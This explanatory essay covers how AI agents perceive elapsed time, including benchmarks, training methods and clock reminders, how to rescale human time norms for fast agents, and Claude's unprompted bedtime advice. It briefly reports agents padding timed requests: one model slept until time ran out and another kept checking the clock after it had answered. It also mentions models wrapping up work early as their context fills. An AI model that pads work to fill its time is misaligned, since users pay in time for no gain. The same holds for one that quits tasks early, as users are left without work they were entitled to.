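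The researchers produced three versions of every conversation, with different pauses before the last question. The typical lengths of the pauses depended on how quickly the information changes:

| Information | Short pause | Medium pause | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly, such as patent records | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes now and then, such as hotel vacancies | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
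| Changes fast, such as share prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

Students and paid online workers read the conversations with their timestamps and chose whether the assistant should answer directly or call the tool. If they were unsure, they could say which way they leaned. At least five people judged each of the 5,592 cases. The researchers threw out surveys from people who repeatedly wanted a new tool call after a short pause but not after a longer one, because those answers were inconsistent.

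Cheng and colleagues scored the answers from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool) and kept only the cases with an average below 0.5 or above 2.5. That left 3,016 cases, in groups of 1,112 and 1,904. The paper's labels and scoring key contradict each other about which group preferred the tool, probably because of an error in the text. They excluded the other 46% of cases because people were unsure or disagreed with one another.

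The researchers then tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. They measured agreement with people as

A = ½ (p_tool + p_direct),

where p_tool is the share of cases in which the model called the tool when people wanted it to, and p_direct is the share in which it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on one and 0% on the other, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

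The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps. Some of the larger models improved when given timestamps, but none scored above 65%. Stating the length of the pause, as in "2 minutes passed", made no difference for most models and added at most four percentage points for a few, so subtracting timestamps was probably not the main difficulty.

Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, even when people thought the old answer was fine. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, even after pauses of similar length. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is. In Wang and colleagues' timestamp experiment, some models similarly relied on the amount of text even when given the correct times.

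The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models rarely referred to the time. A timestamp appeared in only 1% to 3% of these texts, and words such as "time", "date" or "hour" appeared in 9% to 16%. A model can use information without mentioning it, but the low scores suggest that these models mostly did not use the time.

Cheng and colleagues also tried adding a line to the system prompt telling the model that the environment may change and to be aware of the elapsed time, but it had almost no effect. The urgency line in the negotiation study may have worked better because it specified what to do, whereas this line left open what the elapsed time meant. A longer prompt with example rules for when to call a tool helped o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most of the other models.

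### Training on people's preferences

Training worked much better than prompting. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, a method that gives a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here, one response was a tool call and the other a direct answer. The method also required a larger gap between the two where people's preference was clearer. With S as the average score on the scale from 0 to 3, the required margin was

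δ = |S − 1.5|.

The margin was 1.5 when everyone agreed (S was 0 or 3). It was zero when opinion was evenly split, so the model did not have to separate the two responses.

The researchers trained five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five agreed with people much more often after training. Because the test scenarios were new to them, the models must have learned something general about how long different kinds of information last, not just memorized what to do about a patent record or a share price.

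The training data contained people's judgments, so the models learned when people think an answer is out of date. Those judgments are a sensible target for facts about the world, because a hotel room can sell out just as quickly whether a person or a machine is asking. They are less clearly the right target for an agent's decisions about its own work. Cheng and colleagues did not train any larger models, and the models they tested are now old, so current ones may do better than 65% even without such training.

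### Clock readings in the text

The simplest way to give a model the time is to write it into the context, as Codex's time reminders do. *Time-Aware Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the reminders came with version 0.142.0 on 22 June, and that the harness adds each one just before it runs the model. Tech Dev Notes lists the reminders in a test version from 18 June (*Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.2*, 2026) and the clock tool in one from 19 June (*Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.4*, 2026).

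Automatic reminders help when an agent doesn't use the clock tool on its own. A reminder before the first step would have given Fable 5.1 the correct starting time for its 75-second chemistry question. But it would not have interrupted the ten minutes of thinking, because Codex adds reminders only between runs of the model.

The developer sets how often the reminders appear, measured in model requests rather than minutes. An agent that gets a reminder every five requests and starts a ten-minute set of software tests after each request would see the time only once every 50 minutes. A reminder before every request would avoid this but would use some extra tokens. Codex also adds a new reminder when it shortens a long history, so the agent still has the current time after the old text is removed.

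The reminders give the time in UTC, the international reference time, so the date in them can differ from the user's. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* warns that the time matters for requests such as fixing every ticket opened this week, and an agent that mistook UTC for the user's local time could start or end the week on the wrong day.

Developers can also have their own software supply the time. If that software doesn't return a time, Codex stops the turn instead of letting the model continue without a valid one. Vaughan considers this an important safeguard for work with strict deadlines, such as updating a live service within a fixed period. He explains how the feature works but doesn't provide measurements showing whether it improves agents' decisions.

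GitClear's *Codex*, a copy of the release notes for version 0.121.0, lists an earlier update that adds the running time of some external tools to the output the model receives. With this information, an agent may decide to run a slow test less often.

### Training with a timer

Training can also teach a model to keep to a time limit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a high reward more likely. To train on a time budget, one could start a real timer with each task and give a reward only for work that arrives on time:

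R = q if T ≤ B, and R = 0 if T > B.

Here q is the quality of the work, T is the time it took, and B is the time allowed. A model that reasoned for too long or used a slow tool would lose its reward even if its answer was right, so training would encourage it to learn which steps are worth the time.

A model rewarded for finishing within a time budget B might still not learn to use its clock. If all its training ran on equally fast machines, it could earn the reward by stopping after a certain amount of text, and it would then be late on a slower machine. Varying the speed of the machines and tools would make this shortcut unreliable. Developers would also have to choose B, and a model trained only with budgets that suit human workers would not be rewarded for finishing sooner.

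Siavoshian and colleagues trained a model to use elapsed time that does not appear in the text at all. They left the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. The software converts the elapsed time τ, in seconds, into 31 numbers: a sine and a cosine at each of 15 scales from two seconds to a week, plus log(1 + τ). These numbers then adjust the model's internal computation by

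h′ = h + α(γh + β),

where h is the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer of the model. The values γ and β depend on τ, and α controls how strongly they affect the result. At the start of training α is zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before.

In the researchers' benchmark, ChronoState, the prompt describes a situation and the model chooses an action from a list. For example, a stored result might be valid for 300 seconds. If τ is 200, the model should use the result, and if τ is 400, it should fetch a new one. Other questions are about whether a background job has finished or a usage quota has reset.

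| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time as a hidden signal | 93% |
| No elapsed time | 55% |
| Hidden signal with times swapped between cases | 33% |
| Timestamp in the prompt, with training | 99% |

The model did worse with the wrong time than with no time, which is good evidence that the hidden signal influenced its choices. But a written timestamp worked better, as long as the model had been trained to use it. The hidden signal also generalized poorly to new kinds of question. A model trained without questions about quotas answered only 51% of them correctly.

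These results come from the researchers' own benchmark, in which a fixed rule determines every correct answer. Siavoshian and colleagues point out that ordinary code is more reliable for such rules, and they do not claim that their model keeps track of time by itself. One practical advantage of a hidden signal is that a user can't override it by typing a false time into the chat.

### Fixed slices of time

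A third approach changes the model so that its input tracks the passage of time even when nobody is speaking. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* describes a model that handles continuous sound, video and text in slices of 200 milliseconds. It processes 200 milliseconds of input, generates 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats this until the session ends. If the user says nothing, the silence still takes up slices in the context.

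This largely solves the problem of converting tokens into seconds, because n slices always represent

T = 0.2 × n seconds.

A minute is 300 slices whether or not the user is speaking. The company says the model has "a direct sense of elapsed time" and that turn-based voice models can't accurately answer questions such as how long the user took to run a mile.

The post doesn't establish how accurate this sense is. Thinking Machines Lab measures it with TimeSpeak, an internal benchmark in which the model must speak at the right moments. In one example, the user asks for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds. A response counts as correct only if it has the right content and comes at the right time. A model that can count the 20 slices in four seconds could still lose count over the 2,250 in a mile run in seven and a half minutes.

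The company also reports a score of 77.8 on FD-bench 1.5, an existing benchmark for spoken conversation, compared with 54.3 for the best of the other models it lists. The benchmark tests how a model handles interruptions and background speech, so the score shows good timing within a conversation, but it does not show whether the model can estimate a duration.

Keeping a record of silence also uses up context. An hour contains 18,000 slices, and the eight hours between an evening message and a morning reply would contain 144,000. Thinking Machines Lab says very long sessions still need careful context management. If the software removed old slices to make room, the model could no longer work out the total time by counting slices and would again need a written start time.

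### How long is too long?

A clock, whichever form it takes, can at most supply the elapsed time. To decide whether to check something again, give up or send a reminder, an agent must also compare that time with a threshold. It should act when

Δt > θ,

where Δt is the time that has passed and θ is the longest time that is acceptable. The clock gives Δt. The agent has to get θ from somewhere else.

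In ChronoState, the threshold θ is usually in the prompt, so the model only has to compare two numbers. In TicToc, the model has to judge how long a share price or a patent record stays current. This may partly explain why a small model reached 99% on ChronoState while none of the 18 models tested on TicToc scored above 65%. The small model was trained for its task and the 18 models were not, so the difference in difficulty is hard to measure. But people also find thresholds difficult to judge. They did not clearly agree in almost half of the TicToc cases, even though they could see exactly how long each pause had been.

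The negotiators had a deadline of 240 to 360 seconds, but their instructions did not say when to stop holding out for a better offer. The best moment to accept depends on how fast the agent works as well as on the time left. With 137 seconds left, an agent that writes short messages may have time for three more proposals, while an agent that needs 80 seconds per message should probably accept a decent offer now.

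An agent with an accurate clock can still wait too long if it learned how long to wait from human text. Suppose it hands another agent a small coding job that normally takes five minutes, and hears nothing back. If it follows the usual human advice to wait a day before reminding someone, it will wait exactly 24 hours, nearly a full day longer than it should.

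## What would it mean to rescale a norm about time?

An agent that waits 24 hours for a reply about a five-minute coding job is following a rule written for people. Shortening the wait to match its own speed would not necessarily help, because the reply depends on how fast the other agent works. The duration in a norm usually gives some process time to finish, such as a person's thinking, a colleague's reply or a delivery. To rescale the norm, an agent has to work out which process the duration allows for and how fast that process runs.

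### A speed ratio of 600

Take an agent that does three 40-hour weeks of human work in 12 minutes. Three such weeks contain 7,200 minutes, so the agent's speed ratio is

k = 7,200 / 12 = 600.

When a person says "give me a day" about a piece of work, they usually mean a working day of about eight hours, or 28,800 seconds. An agent that works 600 times as fast needs 48 seconds.

A speed ratio holds only for one kind of work, since the same agent may be far faster than a person at writing code and slower at clicking through a desktop program. The ratio also depends on how speed is measured. *The Window is One Work Week*, by the blogger prerat, compares a model's output with human speech at 150 words a minute and counts each word as one token. On that measure, eight hours of human thought come to 72,000 tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce them in 12 minutes, a speed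 ratio of 40.

Seconds are also a poor measure of how much an agent has thought, because hardware and network delays affect response time. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, suggests that the length of deliberation or the computation used may be more informative. The 48 seconds in this example therefore stand for the processing the agent normally does in that time.

### Three clocks

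Let D be the duration that suits people, and let s be the speed of the process that needs the time, relative to its usual speed in human life. The rescaled duration is

t = D / s.

If the time is for the agent's own processing, s is 600. If it is for another person or for an event, such as a delivery or the opening of an office, s is 1, because neither speeds up when the agent does.

| Norm | What the time is for | Adaptation at a ratio of 600 |
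|---|---|---|
| "Give me a day" | The agent's own work | Convert to 48 seconds |
| Allow a colleague 24 hours to reply | The colleague's life and other duties | Keep 24 hours |
| Wait until tomorrow's delivery before ordering more | An event in the world | Keep waiting for the delivery |
| Rest after two hours of work | Recovery from fatigue | Drop |
| "Sleep on it" | Further thought and a fresh look | Replace with a fresh review, or convert to 48 seconds of deliberation |

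An agent that divided every human duration by 600 would remind its colleague after 144 seconds instead of a day, but one that kept every human duration would set aside eight hours for work that takes it 48 seconds.

The rest break becomes unnecessary only if recovery was its sole purpose. If the team also used it to review the work so far, the break still serves that purpose, and its timing depends on the team. If an agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up, it needs a shorter context, and idle time does not shorten it.

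Some things people value take years, however fast the worker is. The essay *Some Things Just Take Time* gives trust, quality and community as examples. An agent could write 600 helpful messages in the time a person writes one, but the recipient would still need months to see whether its advice held up.

An agent can also be too slow for its environment. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes a test in which the small open model Qwen3-8B had to make decisions before a real deadline. Turning on reasoning reduced the average regret of its final decisions, a measure of how far they fell short of the best ones, from 0.277 to 0.037. But the model took 12.5 to 90.9 seconds to reach them and had only about 2 seconds left, so every one came too late. A speed ratio of 600 in office work would not have helped it meet that deadline.

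### When one norm runs on two clocks

Suppose a team's rule is to ask for help after being stuck for an hour. The hour limits wasted effort, so for an agent that works 600 times as fast as a person, it becomes six seconds. But the rule also protects colleagues from constant questions, and their attention has not sped up. If a person asks one question in an eight-hour day, an agent that gets stuck equally often per unit of work would ask one every 48 seconds, or 600 in the same day.

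Converting the hour would therefore defeat half of the rule's purpose. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. A better adaptation would separate the two purposes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proposes a model in which an agent can submit a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The question stays pending until the person is available, and the agent withdraws it if it finds the answer first. The agent could then stop its failed attempts after six seconds without expecting anyone to answer that quickly.

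### Sleeping on a decision

Sleeping on a decision gives a person more time to think, lets strong feelings fade and makes it easier to see the problem afresh. New information may also arrive overnight. An agent can rescale the thinking time to match its own speed, but new information won't arrive any sooner.

*Rational Delay*, a philosophy paper, argues that because reasoning takes time, there is always a lag between gaining new reasons and fully responding to them. A fast agent with limited powers has a shorter lag, but it still needs some time to think, so a rule to think before committing makes sense for it too.

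More time doesn't guarantee a better result. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on the same tasks for different lengths of time, with the longest request typically 16 times the shortest. Between the shortest and longest requests, the score stayed the same for nearly two thirds of the tasks and rose for only about a quarter. In 14 of 158 runs with classifiable transcripts, GPT-6 Astra appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. In one run, Fable 5.1 had its answer to an exam question about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

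An agent that treated "sleep on it" this way would wait the 48 seconds and gain nothing. If the purpose is to catch mistakes, it could give the decision to a new session that has not seen the original reasoning, or have another model argue against it. The delay should last as long as that review takes, which might be less than 48 seconds or much more.

An empty pause can also mislead the user. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* notes that people may read a delay as a sign that the AI is thinking.

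### What makes a time reasonable?

Commercial law has long had rules that let an action's purpose determine a duration instead of fixing it in advance. Under *Reasonable Time; Seasonableness* (New York State Senate, 2014), from the state's text of the Uniform Commercial Code, whether a time is reasonable "depends on the nature, purpose, and circumstances of the action".

The United Nations convention on the international sale of goods has a similar rule for accepting an offer. According to CISG-online's *Art. 18 CISG*, if the person making the offer sets no deadline, the acceptance must arrive within a reasonable time, taking into account "the rapidity of the means of communication". This rescales only the time spent on communication. Suppose a letter takes three days each way and the buyer needs two days to decide, for a total of eight days. Email removes the six days in the post, but the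 buyer still needs two days to decide, even if the seller uses an agent that is 600 times faster than a person. Those two days have a reason to shrink only if the buyer also lets an agent decide.

Under the same article, a spoken offer normally requires an immediate answer. The CISG Advisory Council (2024), a group of legal scholars, extends this rule to electronic exchanges only when both parties know they are communicating live and can respond at once. An agent's quick message therefore doesn't by itself oblige a person to answer quickly.

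The law doesn't prevent every bad rescaling, though. The article sets no minimum for a deadline that the person making the offer chooses. On the Council's reading, such a deadline normally runs from when the email is sent, so an agent could email an offer that lasts 48 seconds and expires before the buyer opens the message.

### Promises between fast and slow parties

If the agent tells a client, "I'll hold this price for a day," the client will take that to mean a day on the calendar and plan accordingly. The agent can't fairly withdraw the price after 144 seconds on the grounds that this is a day at its own speed. It can rescale the duration before making the promise, by offering a shorter period in plain terms, but afterwards it should keep to the duration the client relied on.

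A promise to finish work is different, because the day is usually only an upper limit. If the agent says "I'll have it by tomorrow" and delivers in 48 seconds, the client loses at most the chance to plan for an earlier delivery.

If a person promises to reply within an hour, an agent that works 600 times as fast as a person could do 600 hours of human work in that time, or 15 forty-hour weeks. That may be a good reason to give the agent other work while it waits, but the reply is still due within an hour, not six seconds. If two agents work at 60 and 600 times human speed, "a day" of eight working hours could mean eight minutes to one and 48 seconds to the other, so they would do better to state a clock time.

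### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period protects people from decisions they make in haste or under pressure. If a buyer has 14 days to cancel a purchase, dividing that by 600 leaves about 34 minutes. That would be far too short for a person to try the product and think about the cost, even if an agent placed the order.

Even a short delay can change people's judgments. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on the rule's wording than those who had to answer within 4 seconds, possibly because the delay let them suppress an immediate moral reaction. A model that computes nothing during a pause gets no such benefit.

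Financial markets have a cooling-off period on a machine's timescale. During the crash of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-Mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index, for five seconds. The official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices stabilized once trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds gives a person very little time to reconsider a trade, so the pause presumably worked largely through trading programs.

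The same five seconds might not suit another purpose. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well that day but could be too short after a major news event. Programs can adjust their orders within seconds, but people need longer to learn what happened and decide what it means.

### Time to object

An agent might write to its manager, "I'll switch the customers to the new system tomorrow unless you object." The manager then has about a day to see the message, understand the change and stop it. If that day were rescaled to 48 seconds, the manager would have no real chance to do so.

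Giving the manager the usual 24 hours to object may still not be enough. A human employee might send one notice for each day's work, but the agent could do 600 days' work in a day and send 600. The manager couldn't read them all in time. To protect the manager's chance to object, the agent would also have to limit how much it submits for approval at once.

The time a person takes to approve something can show whether their consent is meaningful. A manager who approves a hundred-page change in four seconds has almost certainly not read it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal.

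A time limit also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. Under the UN sales convention, silence alone does not count as acceptance. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a framework for teams of agents, has a similar safeguard. When a wait expires, the question stays unresolved, and the software can pass it to the supervisor of the agent responsible. That seems right for anything hard to undo, because a longer wait helps only if the person sees the message.

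### Does a fast agent live through more time?

One could argue that an agent running at 600 times human speed experiences 600 hours in every clock hour, so all its waits should shrink. In a related discussion about welfare, philosophers ask whether a pain is worse when it feels longer. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds could have far more welfare than people, partly because they could fit more experience into the same time. According to *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a common defence of this view is that we already measure happiness and suffering from the subject's point of view, so we should measure time that way too.

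Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, disagrees. He first separates judged duration, a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, how time seems to pass. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. Only felt duration could plausibly matter, so he asks what it consists of.

On one theory, time feels slow when a person's thoughts run fast compared with the events around them. Mogensen replies that having faster thoughts during a pain does not in itself make the pain worse. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels slower when there are more frames per second. He sees no reason why dividing the same pain into more frames should make it worse. If there were unconscious gaps between the frames, adding frames could increase the total time spent in pain, but then clock time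 in pain would be what mattered.

The strongest intuition on the other side comes from simulation. Mogensen imagines a computer that replays the entire mental life of a woman called Simone, once in under an hour and once over decades. Both runs perform the same computation, so it seems that both lives must contain the same amount of welfare. He answers that an abstract computation has an order of steps but no durations, whereas real experience takes time, so the abstract description may leave out something that matters. A commenter under Mogensen's abstract on the Effective Altruism Forum tries to save the argument by replacing the computer with two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other.

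Most norms about time don't depend on felt duration. A rule about deliberation allows time for a computation, which gives the same decision at any speed, whether or not the agent feels anything. Felt duration would matter for norms that protect the agent itself, such as a limit on unpleasant work, if the agent has experiences at all. Even then, a model wouldn't experience a long wait for a colleague, because it isn't running during the wait. Nor would the colleague have more time to reply if the agent felt more time pass.

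### What mimicry and understanding predict

An experimenter can't tell from a single answer whether a model is mimicking a human norm or understands its purpose, so they have to change the speeds involved and see whether the right durations change too.

Let W be the time a model chooses to wait, k_A the agent's stated speed ratio and k_O the other party's. One can then fit

log W = a + b log k_A + c log k_O + ε,

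where a is a constant and ε is the remaining error. If b is −1, an agent that is ten times faster waits a tenth as long, and if b is 0, its own speed makes no difference. The coefficient c does the same for the other party's speed.

| What the time is for | Mimicry | Dividing everything by the agent's speed | Understanding of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own work or thought | b = 0, c = 0 | b = −1, c = 0 | b = −1, c = 0 |
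| The other party's reply | b = 0, c = 0 | b = −1, c = 0 | b = 0, c = −1 |
| An event in the world | b = 0, c = 0 | b = −1, c = 0 | b = 0, c = 0 |
| Recovery from fatigue | The usual break | A shorter break | No break |

Assigning −1 to the other party's reply assumes that the timing of the reply depends only on how fast that party works. For a person, the hours they are available usually matter more than how fast they read.

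Another test is to express the same purpose in different words. A model that understands the purpose should give roughly the same wait for "let it sit overnight" and "leave time for second thoughts", whereas a model that copies phrases may give different waits.

A subtler form of mimicry could produce short waits. Training text also describes AI as fast, so a model might shorten every duration whenever it reads the words "AI agent". It would then give similar answers for ratios of 60 and 600, and would wrongly shorten the wait for an AI that works no faster than a person.

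### An experiment that could tell them apart

No published study seems to have varied both parties' speeds while holding a norm's purpose fixed. The wording experiment in AgentTime changed who would do a task, but asked only for estimates of working time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave open whether an agent's estimates would improve if it knew its own generation speed. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) varied the other party's country, and asked models how much money would make up for extra waiting. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) used stories to test five illusions about time. Models showed the same illusions as people and chose the expected answer 17 percentage points more often on average. We would expect this from mimicry, but the study didn't involve a rule or an agent's speed.

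The closest study is by Nunes and colleagues, who gave models rules such as a ban on shoes in a flat, meant to keep the floor clean. They varied whether someone violated the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. In another experiment, they told models either to answer within 4 seconds or to reflect for 15 seconds. The models answered with a single token, so neither instruction changed how long they could think. The instructions had no effect on the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, giving less weight to purpose when told to reflect, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave it more.

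The researchers suggest that a competent model should ignore a time limit that affects only people. But they had told the models that they were participants in a study, so a model may have been playing its role well when it answered like a hurried person. The researchers also had the models judge whether someone broke a rule, and never asked them to choose a duration.

A direct test could work as follows:

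1. **Write 40 new scenarios**, ten for each row of the table above. Each states the purpose of the time and mentions another party, even where that party is irrelevant.
2. **Vary the agent's speed.** It does three 40-hour weeks of human work in three weeks, in two hours or in 12 minutes, which gives ratios of 1, 60 and 600.
3. **Vary the other party.** It is a person, or an AI agent with a ratio of 1, 60 or 600. The slow AI shows whether the model responds to the speed or just to the word "AI".
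4. **Write each version in three ways**, one with a stock phrase such as "sleep on it", one in plain words and one in an unfamiliar setting.
5. **Ask what the agent should do and how long it should wait.** The model may choose no wait or a different action, and those answers go into separate categories because a wait of zero has no logarithm.

This makes 36 versions of each scenario, or 1,440 prompts. Ten fresh sessions per prompt would give 14,400 answers per model. The question should make clear whose wait it is about, as Garikaparthi did when he asked which task would take "YOU (the AI)" longer. It should also let the model choose the unit, since a request for seconds could lead the model to give a shorter time.

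A small addition would test more directly whether a model understands a rule's purpose. The rule "wait a day before merging the change" could stay the same while its stated reason varied: to let a colleague object, to let a 20-hour test finish, or to let the author find mistakes. A model that only mimics people would wait a day in all three cases, whereas one that understands the reasons should wait the day for the colleague, merge once the test has passed, and review the change instead of waiting when the aim is to find mistakes.

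A good result would show only that a model can rescale a norm when someone tells it the speeds and the purpose. Some prompts should therefore replace the speeds with timestamped logs that the model could use to work them out, and others should leave out the purpose.

What a model recommends may also differ from what it does as an agent. *ARE* (2025) describes a simulated environment whose clock stops while the model generates text, then advances by the time generation took. Another mode leaves generation time out. An experimenter could presumably multiply the generation time by a chosen factor to make the same agent actually faster or slower in the simulated world. The colleague's speed could be set separately, much as Cheng et al. used different speeds for a user's reading, a user's writing and a model's generation. The software would then record when the agent sent its reminder.

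## How do models apply human norms about time?

No one has yet published an experiment like that, but models do apply human norms about time in ordinary conversation. The best-known example is Claude's habit of telling people to go to bed. Researchers have also tested how models respond to a user in a hurry and how they choose between a reward now and a larger one later.

### Bedtime at half past eight in the morning

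In the spring of 2026, hundreds of people on Reddit complained that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found complaints going back months. Claude told some users simply to "get some rest", and told one, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" Another user wrote that Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning and said they would continue in the morning. Some users found the messages thoughtful, others annoying.

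The norm of going to bed when it is late applies here without rescaling, because the person who would sleep is human. Claude's mistake at 8:30 was to apply this reasonable norm without knowing the time. The user may have worked all night and needed rest, but "in the morning" would still have been wrong because it was already morning.

In a post, Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called Claude's habit of telling users to go to sleep a "bit of a character tic", which describes the habit but doesn't explain it. He said the company hoped to fix it in future models. Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026) dates the post to 11 May. According to IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026), he added that Claude sometimes tells him to sleep during the day, and that the advice is very useful when it is right but too "coddling" at times.

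### What could cause it

Jan Liphardt, a professor of bioengineering at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may just be repeating what its training text contains in similar situations. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested that Anthropic might have put something in the system prompt that encourages the messages, or that Claude might produce closing phrases such as "good night" when its context window is nearly full.

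IBM lists some of the theories that circulated online. One points to Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, which asks Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing and not to foster excessive engagement. Another holds that Anthropic wants to save computing power. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | When the messages should appear | What should reduce them |
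|---|---|---|
| Training text | When a conversation reads like a late-night session | Taking out cues such as talk of tiredness |
| Trained concern for wellbeing | When the user seems tired or overworked | Signs that the user is rested |
| Hidden instructions | In Claude's apps, but not where developers write their own system prompt | A change to the prompt |
| A filling context | Near the context limit, at any hour | A new conversation |
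| Saving computing power | When demand is high | Spare capacity |

The last explanation is the weakest. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Anthropic had just arranged to get much more computing capacity from SpaceX. The behavior would also be an odd way to save computation, since the model has to run again when a user writes back to say that it is morning.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also doubts the wellbeing theory because Claude gets no information about how much a person uses it. But the current conversation is a record of use. A model with 200 messages in its context has some reason to think the user has been busy for a while, though it can't be sure because the messages are undated.

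The published system prompts offer little support for the idea that hidden instructions caused the behavior people complained about. Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's latest public model when the complaints made the news. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) gives several dated versions of the model's core prompt. The earliest and latest both ask for consistent care for the person's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", but neither mentions sleep, breaks or session length. The July prompt in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) doesn't mention them either.

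However, these prompts are only part of what Claude receives. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The published text also refers to a reminder that Anthropic adds to the user's message in long conversations, but doesn't include its wording. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt. The model answered that the rule came from one of several other blocks of instructions covering features such as memory and past chats. The unpublished instructions could therefore include a line about rest.

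A developer with direct access to the model could settle much of this by replaying a long conversation without a system prompt. If Claude still told the user to go to bed, the behaviour would not need a hidden instruction.

Coding agents provide some support for the idea that Claude tells users to sleep because its context is filling up. An engineer at Anthropic describes "context anxiety", in which a model starts to wrap up its work as it nears what it believes is its context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that the engineer had to clear the context and hand the work to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing it, and Opus 4.5 is older than Opus 4.7, so context anxiety is a doubtful explanation for complaints in May 2026, though Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't say which models the users had. Context anxiety would also explain only why Claude tries to end a conversation. Claude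 could do that by suggesting a new chat, so the advice to sleep must have another source.

Training text is the obvious source of the words, but it can't fully explain the advice, because other companies' models learn from much the same kind of text and these complaints were about Claude. Something in Claude's post-training has probably made the advice more likely. Anthropic describes post-training as refining a human-like character that the model learned in pretraining, and a caring friend who says good night would be one such character.

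According to Exame, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. OpenAI traced this to a playful personality option called "Nerdy", whose training reward had favoured metaphors about such creatures. The habit then spread to users who had never chosen that option. A post-training reward for warm replies could have spread bedtime advice in the same way, but nobody has shown that it did.

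### A long transcript and an old time

Claude's writing speed may be another reason it tells users to go to bed. Two people talking at 150 words a minute would need five hours to exchange 45,000 words, and by then one of them might suggest going to bed. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, counting one token per word, can produce the same amount in seven and a half minutes. In Wang and colleagues' timestamp test, some models judged time by the amount of text. If Claude judges tiredness the same way, it will suggest going to bed too early. Suggesting rest to a tired user would still be appropriate, but the amount of text that signals tiredness in human conversations would need to be adjusted for Claude's speed.

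The date and time in the system prompt could be another source of error. If the software fills them in only when a conversation starts, a user who began at 11 p.m. and came back at 8:30 the next morning would still appear to be up late. Claude would then say what the Reddit user reported. If this is the cause, the wrong messages should be most common in conversations that people resume the next day.

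An experimenter could replay the same conversation with the user's local time given as 8:30 a.m. or 11:30 p.m., and separately vary the conversation's length and the system prompt. If Claude gave the same advice at both times, its advice would be based on the other text rather than the stated time. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a cause or confirmed a fix.

### When the user is in a hurry

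A user who writes "I'm in a hurry" tells the model that time is limited, which Claude didn't know at 8:30. The model can then keep its reply short without a clock.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 2,017 questions from three existing sets, on common sense (OpenbookQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and advanced science (GPQA Diamond). They put each question to the six models from the timestamp test five times in a normal version and five times in an urgent one. Both versions asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the urgent one added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now."

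| Questions | Average change in reply length | Change in accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | −10.6% | −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points |
| School mathematics | −8.4% | −0.3 to +0.9 points |
| Advanced science | −5.5% | +0.2 to +4.2 points |

Nearly every model wrote less when the user was in a hurry, and accuracy barely fell. Qwen-2.5-72B shortened its answers the most, by about a fifth on the common-sense questions. Only Llama-3.1-8B wrote slightly more, also on those questions.

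Accuracy on the science questions rose for all six models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the urgent wording leads models to reason more efficiently, with fewer chances to go wrong. But three models gained less than half a percentage point, and the largest gain, 4.2 points, is about eight of the 198 questions, so chance may account for some of the improvement.

The replies didn't become short enough to help much. QwQ-32B's average reply to a science question fell from 6,847 tokens to 6,332. At 100 tokens a second, the user would wait 63 seconds instead of 68. Qwen-2.5-72B cut its replies to common-sense questions from 206 tokens to 164, which saves less than half a second of writing but perhaps ten seconds of reading. A person helping someone in a hurry would probably give the answer first and leave out the working. The instruction to reason step by step may have stopped the models from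 doing this.

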